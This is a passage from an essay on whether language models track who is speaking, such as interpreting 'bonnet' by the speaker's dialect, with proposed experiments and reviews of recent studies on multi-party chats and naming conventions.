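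Suppose the two sets are equally large and the first $k$ statements of an article all come from set A. A type B author can't have written it. A type O author would produce such a run with probability $1/2^k$, so the chance that the author is type O is $1/(2^k+1)$. Only a type O author would continue with a statement from set B, and would do so half the time. Therefore

$$P(\text{next statement from B}) = \frac{1}{2(2^k+1)}.$$

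This is 1/6 after one statement and 1/66 after five. The derivation involves authors, but the formula's only variable is $k$, so a program that counted statements and looked up the answer in a table would make the same predictions as one that reasoned about who was writing.

The probe's 98% accuracy in identifying the type of author doesn't show whether the network modelled the author or only associated words with each other. Given five statements, a mistake is unavoidable only when a type O author happens to have drawn all five from one set. That happens in 1/16 of type O articles, or 1/48 of all articles, so the best possible accuracy is 97.9%. The network's state evidently contained almost all the available information about the author, but a count of the statements from each set contains the same information. Setting the network's starting state to the average for type A may have had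 the same effect as showing it several type A statements.

The same holds for "bonnet". A perfect predictor of human text would give the probabilities you get by summing over everyone who might be speaking, however it arrived at them. Such a predictor would produce the basic dialect effect, so we can't tell from the effect whether there is a partner model behind it.

Real models have limited capacity, however, which favours summarising the cues internally. Suppose there are 1,000 cues to dialect and 1,000 words whose meaning depends on it. Storing a separate association for each pair would take a million associations. A model that first combined the cues into an estimate of dialect, and then applied the estimate to each word, would need only about 2,000. Training should therefore push a model towards forming such an estimate. But the estimate might be "this text is American" rather than "this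 person is American", and in a document with one author there is no difference between the two.

### What modelling should require

Beyond predicting well, a partner model has to attach the dialect to the right person. When an American and a Briton take part in the same conversation, a simple measure of this is

$$S = P(\text{hat} \mid \text{the American writes "bonnet"}) - P(\text{hat} \mid \text{the Briton writes "bonnet"}),$$

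where both cases contain the same introductions and differ only in who writes the word. A model that only registers how American the text is should have an $S$ of about zero. A model that keeps the two people apart should have a positive one.

Demanding much more would be unreasonable. The British listeners in the accent experiments seem to have relied on what they knew about a group, so a chatbot shouldn't have to recognise individuals to count as having a partner model of dialect. Nor should the model have to store its estimate separately from the text. When Sam writes "bonnet", a model might use Sam's earlier mention of Chicago to interpret the word, and that is still a representation tied to Sam. If defenders of association allow this, their account includes a partner model.

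No experiment on behaviour can rule out the possibility that a model is using a large enough table of associations between words. But such a table would need a separate entry for every combination of people, words and order of speaking. The less likely the tested combinations are to have occurred in the training data, the less believable this explanation is.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers could note that the writer is British and what "bonnet" means in Britain, then answer accordingly. This would show that it can use the information when it reasons in writing first, but not that the information guides its ordinary interpretation of words. The experiments should therefore ask for an immediate one-word reply, for much the same reason that Cai and colleagues timed their human listeners.

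### Two speakers in one conversation

In the most direct test, two people share a chat with a model, and each message begins with the writer's name. Sam mentions growing up in Chicago, and Alex mentions growing up in Leeds. They then play the word association game, taking turns typing words that show no sign of dialect, until one of them types "bonnet".

If the model has a partner model of each person, it should reply "hat" more often to Sam, who is from Chicago, than to Alex, who is from Leeds, as human listeners did when British and American voices alternated. The association account predicts no difference, because "Chicago" and "Leeds" are both in the conversation whoever types the word. In half of the conversations, Sam should come from Leeds and Alex from Chicago, in case one of the names suggests a country. The order of the introductions should also vary, since a model might give more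 weight to the later one.

Nobody seems to have published this test with dialect words. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar set-up. The researchers scripted 40 conversations in a virtual room between two people and an AI agent, and gave the two people opposite traits, such as different tastes in spicy food. The agent had to decide whether each remark was meant for it. The wording of some remarks didn't make this clear, and the researchers tested whether telling the agent which way each person was facing helped. The table shows how often two of the models were right about these ambiguous remarks.

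| Ambiguous remarks | Qwen3.6 without / with direction | Mistral Small 3.2 without / with direction |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker faces the intended listener | 56% / 99.5% | 70% / 96.5% |
| Speaker faces someone else | 55% / 9% | 62.5% / 12% |

Both models relied almost entirely on which way the speaker was facing. This was reasonable, because the wording gave them little else to go on and the intended listener was specified only in the researchers' script. But it isn't clear that the models connected the direction with the right person. In the paper's example, the silent person is looking at the speaker, so the words "looking at you" appear only when the speaker faces the agent. If this held throughout, a model could respond to those words without working out who was talking. A third model, Nemotron 3, did poorly even in the clear cases, answering 62% of the remarks that were plainly meant for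 the other person.

A second experiment is closer to the question of partner models. One of two people asked the agent about the other, and the agent answered better when it had both people's profiles. This suggests that models can attach traits to the right person when the text labels them clearly. With both profiles, the agents were also more likely to reveal things the person being asked about had never mentioned in the conversation, which happened in up to 45% of one model's answers.

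In *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026), several users took turns with one voice assistant. Its replies suited the right user 36% of the time when all their histories were mixed together, and 61% when the system recognised each voice and retrieved only that person's history. The 36% result is weak evidence against partner models, because the assistant had no labels to tell the users apart. But even with separate histories, 39% of replies didn't suit the user.

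*VoxPrivacy* (2026), a test of whether speech models keep one speaker's secrets from another, found that most models could follow a conversation between several speakers when no secrets were involved. But open-source models made disproportionately many mistakes when the speaker changed, as if the same person were still talking. A model that made this mistake would interpret Alex's "bonnet" as if Sam had said it, so its $S$ would be small even if it had formed a good partner model of Sam.

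### A British friend

The second test needs only one user, who mentions another person. In one version the user writes "I'm from Chicago and my friend Alex is from Leeds", and in the other "I'm from Leeds and my friend Alex is from Chicago". In both versions, the user then types "bonnet".

Only the first user is American, so a partner model predicts more hats in the first version. The two versions contain the same words, so simple association predicts no difference. If the language model gives more weight to the city it read last, association predicts more hats in the second version. Repeating the test with the friend mentioned first would reverse any effect of order but not the effect of a partner model.

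Comparing these two versions is better than mentioning a British friend in an American's introduction and checking whether the replies change. An American with a friend in Leeds is a little more likely to know and use British words, so even an ideal listener's replies would change slightly.

In the chatbot experiments on "bonnet" and similar words, only the user was given a nationality, so the experiments tested neither prediction. Indirect evidence suggests that language models can attach a property to one thing in a text without applying it to everything else. Andreas describes a 2021 study in which Li and colleagues examined models that processed text adventures and instructions for laboratory experiments. Linear probes could read the state of particular objects from the models' activations with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker so that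 it represented an empty one, the models no longer generated instructions to pour the beaker out.

Tracking a beaker's contents is quite different from tracking a friend's dialect, because the text describes when someone fills or empties a beaker. But a model would need to keep two people apart in much the same way as it keeps two beakers apart. The lecture by Viégas and Wattenberg compares owning a Rolls-Royce with mentioning someone else who owns one, and the comparison suggests that chatbots do this to some extent for people's wealth.

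### A word quoted from someone else

Users sometimes type a word that someone else chose. Suppose a user from Chicago writes: "My cousin is from Leeds. We each left a one-word note on the fridge. His says 'bonnet'. What does it mean?" A second version of the prompt replaces "His" with "Mine".

The prompts differ by one word, but a model that keeps track of who wrote which note should favour the car part for the cousin's note and the hat for the user's. The association account predicts the same answer to both, unless the words "his" and "mine" themselves have an effect. For example, "his" might make cars slightly more likely and bonnets for babies less so. The test should therefore also include a British user with an American cousin. An association with "his" would push the answer towards cars in both families, whereas a partner model would push it towards cars in the first and hats in the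 second.

This test goes beyond the usual partner model, because the cousin isn't taking part in the conversation. A model could interpret its user's words correctly but fail here because it treats everything in a message as the user's own words. It would then have a partner model but apply it too widely. If a model instead interpreted the cousin's note correctly but was unaffected by who was typing in the shared chat, that would suggest it uses a person's background only when a question draws attention to it.

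The experiments in which users stated or hinted at a dialect did not include quoted words, so they don't test this prediction either. GPT-3's story about Syd and Lou suggests that a model can keep track of what different people know, but it doesn't show whether the model would use that to work out what their words mean.

### The same introduction in another chat role

The sentence "I am an American English speaker" describes the user in a user message and the chatbot in a chatbot message. A system message can avoid this ambiguity by stating who is American, so the simplest test puts "The user is American. The assistant is British." there in one version and swaps the nationalities in the other.

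Word association is a poor test of whether a chatbot takes the speaker into account, because a chatbot playing a British character might answer "car" to "bonnet" no matter who typed it. An order for red pants is a better test, because the chatbot has to work out whether the customer wants trousers or underwear, whatever it would call the item itself.

The experiment should also use all four combinations of user and assistant nationality, not just these two versions, so that researchers can measure the effect of each separately. In the first accent experiment, people's own dialect influenced their interpretation much more than the speaker's accent did. A chatbot playing a British shop assistant might similarly favor the underwear meaning, even with an American customer.

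If the language model only responds to nationality words in the context, changing the user's nationality and changing the assistant's should have effects of about the same size, because "British" is present in either case. If the language model has a partner model, changing the user's nationality should have an effect even when the assistant's stays the same, and the effect should depend on the label "user". A larger effect from the assistant's nationality would fit the role-play view. It would mean the introduction mainly influences the character who is listening, though this character could also have a partner model.

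There is already evidence that describing the character who answers can greatly affect how truthful a model's answers are. In a test of common misconceptions that Andreas discusses, Lin and colleagues told a model that a careful "Professor Smith" had given the answers, and the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories reduced it to below 20%. These prompts described or imitated the speaker giving the answers rather than the person asking the questions.

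If the test relies only on the role marks, it may also find no effect, because some models don't clearly separate the roles internally. Stating the roles in words avoids this problem.

### An invented word with two meanings

All of these tests depend on associations between countries and words that a model learned in training. A test can avoid these associations by using an invented word. For example, Sam might write "I call my bicycle pump a dax" and Alex might write "In our house a dax is a blanket". After some unrelated conversation, one of them asks "Where did I leave my dax?" and the model has to name the object.

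If the language model has a partner model of each person, it should choose the pump for Sam and the blanket for Alex. Under the association account, both meanings are available whoever asks, so it should choose the more recent one or alternate between them. The test is also stricter than the others in that the model has to remember something about Sam in particular, because knowing that Sam is American doesn't help.

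A model could pass this test by finding the earlier message with Sam's name on it and copying the meaning. That would link the word to Sam, but it would be a very limited model of the speaker. A harder test would check whether the model can generalize from what Sam has said. For example, if Sam has used several invented names for tools and Alex has used several for bedding, the model could guess that a new invented name means a tool when Sam uses it and bedding when Alex does.

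The closest published results are about conceptual pacts, which are agreements between partners on what to call something. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one partner describes an abstract shape and the other tries to find it among 20. They compared these games with recordings of 42 human pairs. To test whether partners used the same words because of their shared history, they also created artificial pairs by combining a round from one pair with a round from another pair about the same shape at a similar stage of the game.

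The odds of human partners using shared words were about seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. With GPT-5, 97.9% of turns contained shared words in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. Near the end of the game, people's descriptions had about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5's had about 90%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents succeed through detailed descriptions rather than agreements with a particular partner.

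That is a fair description of what the agents did, but it doesn't show that they couldn't form such agreements. With figures near 98%, real pairs had hardly any room to do better. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens and people's about 7, so two GPT-5 descriptions of the same shape would almost certainly share words. Both partners were also copies of the same model, so they already had the same vocabulary and didn't need to negotiate one. Nothing in the game rewarded short descriptions. The agents also had fewer chances to develop names, because a game ended as soon as one of them revealed a shape's label. They referred to each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

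Other figures in the paper do not rule out a small effect of shared history. Real GPT-5 pairs had about 3.4 distinct groups of shared words per round, and artificial pairs had 2.2. Part of this difference probably arose because the real games were longer, which gave words more chances to recur.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results. Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models could understand a partner's increasingly short names but did not shorten their own. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) got models to form conventions only when training rewarded both success and short messages. A model that fails to create naming agreements may therefore still be able to understand someone else's. The invented word would test understanding directly. The model has to choose between a pump and a blanket, so a long reply wouldn't help.
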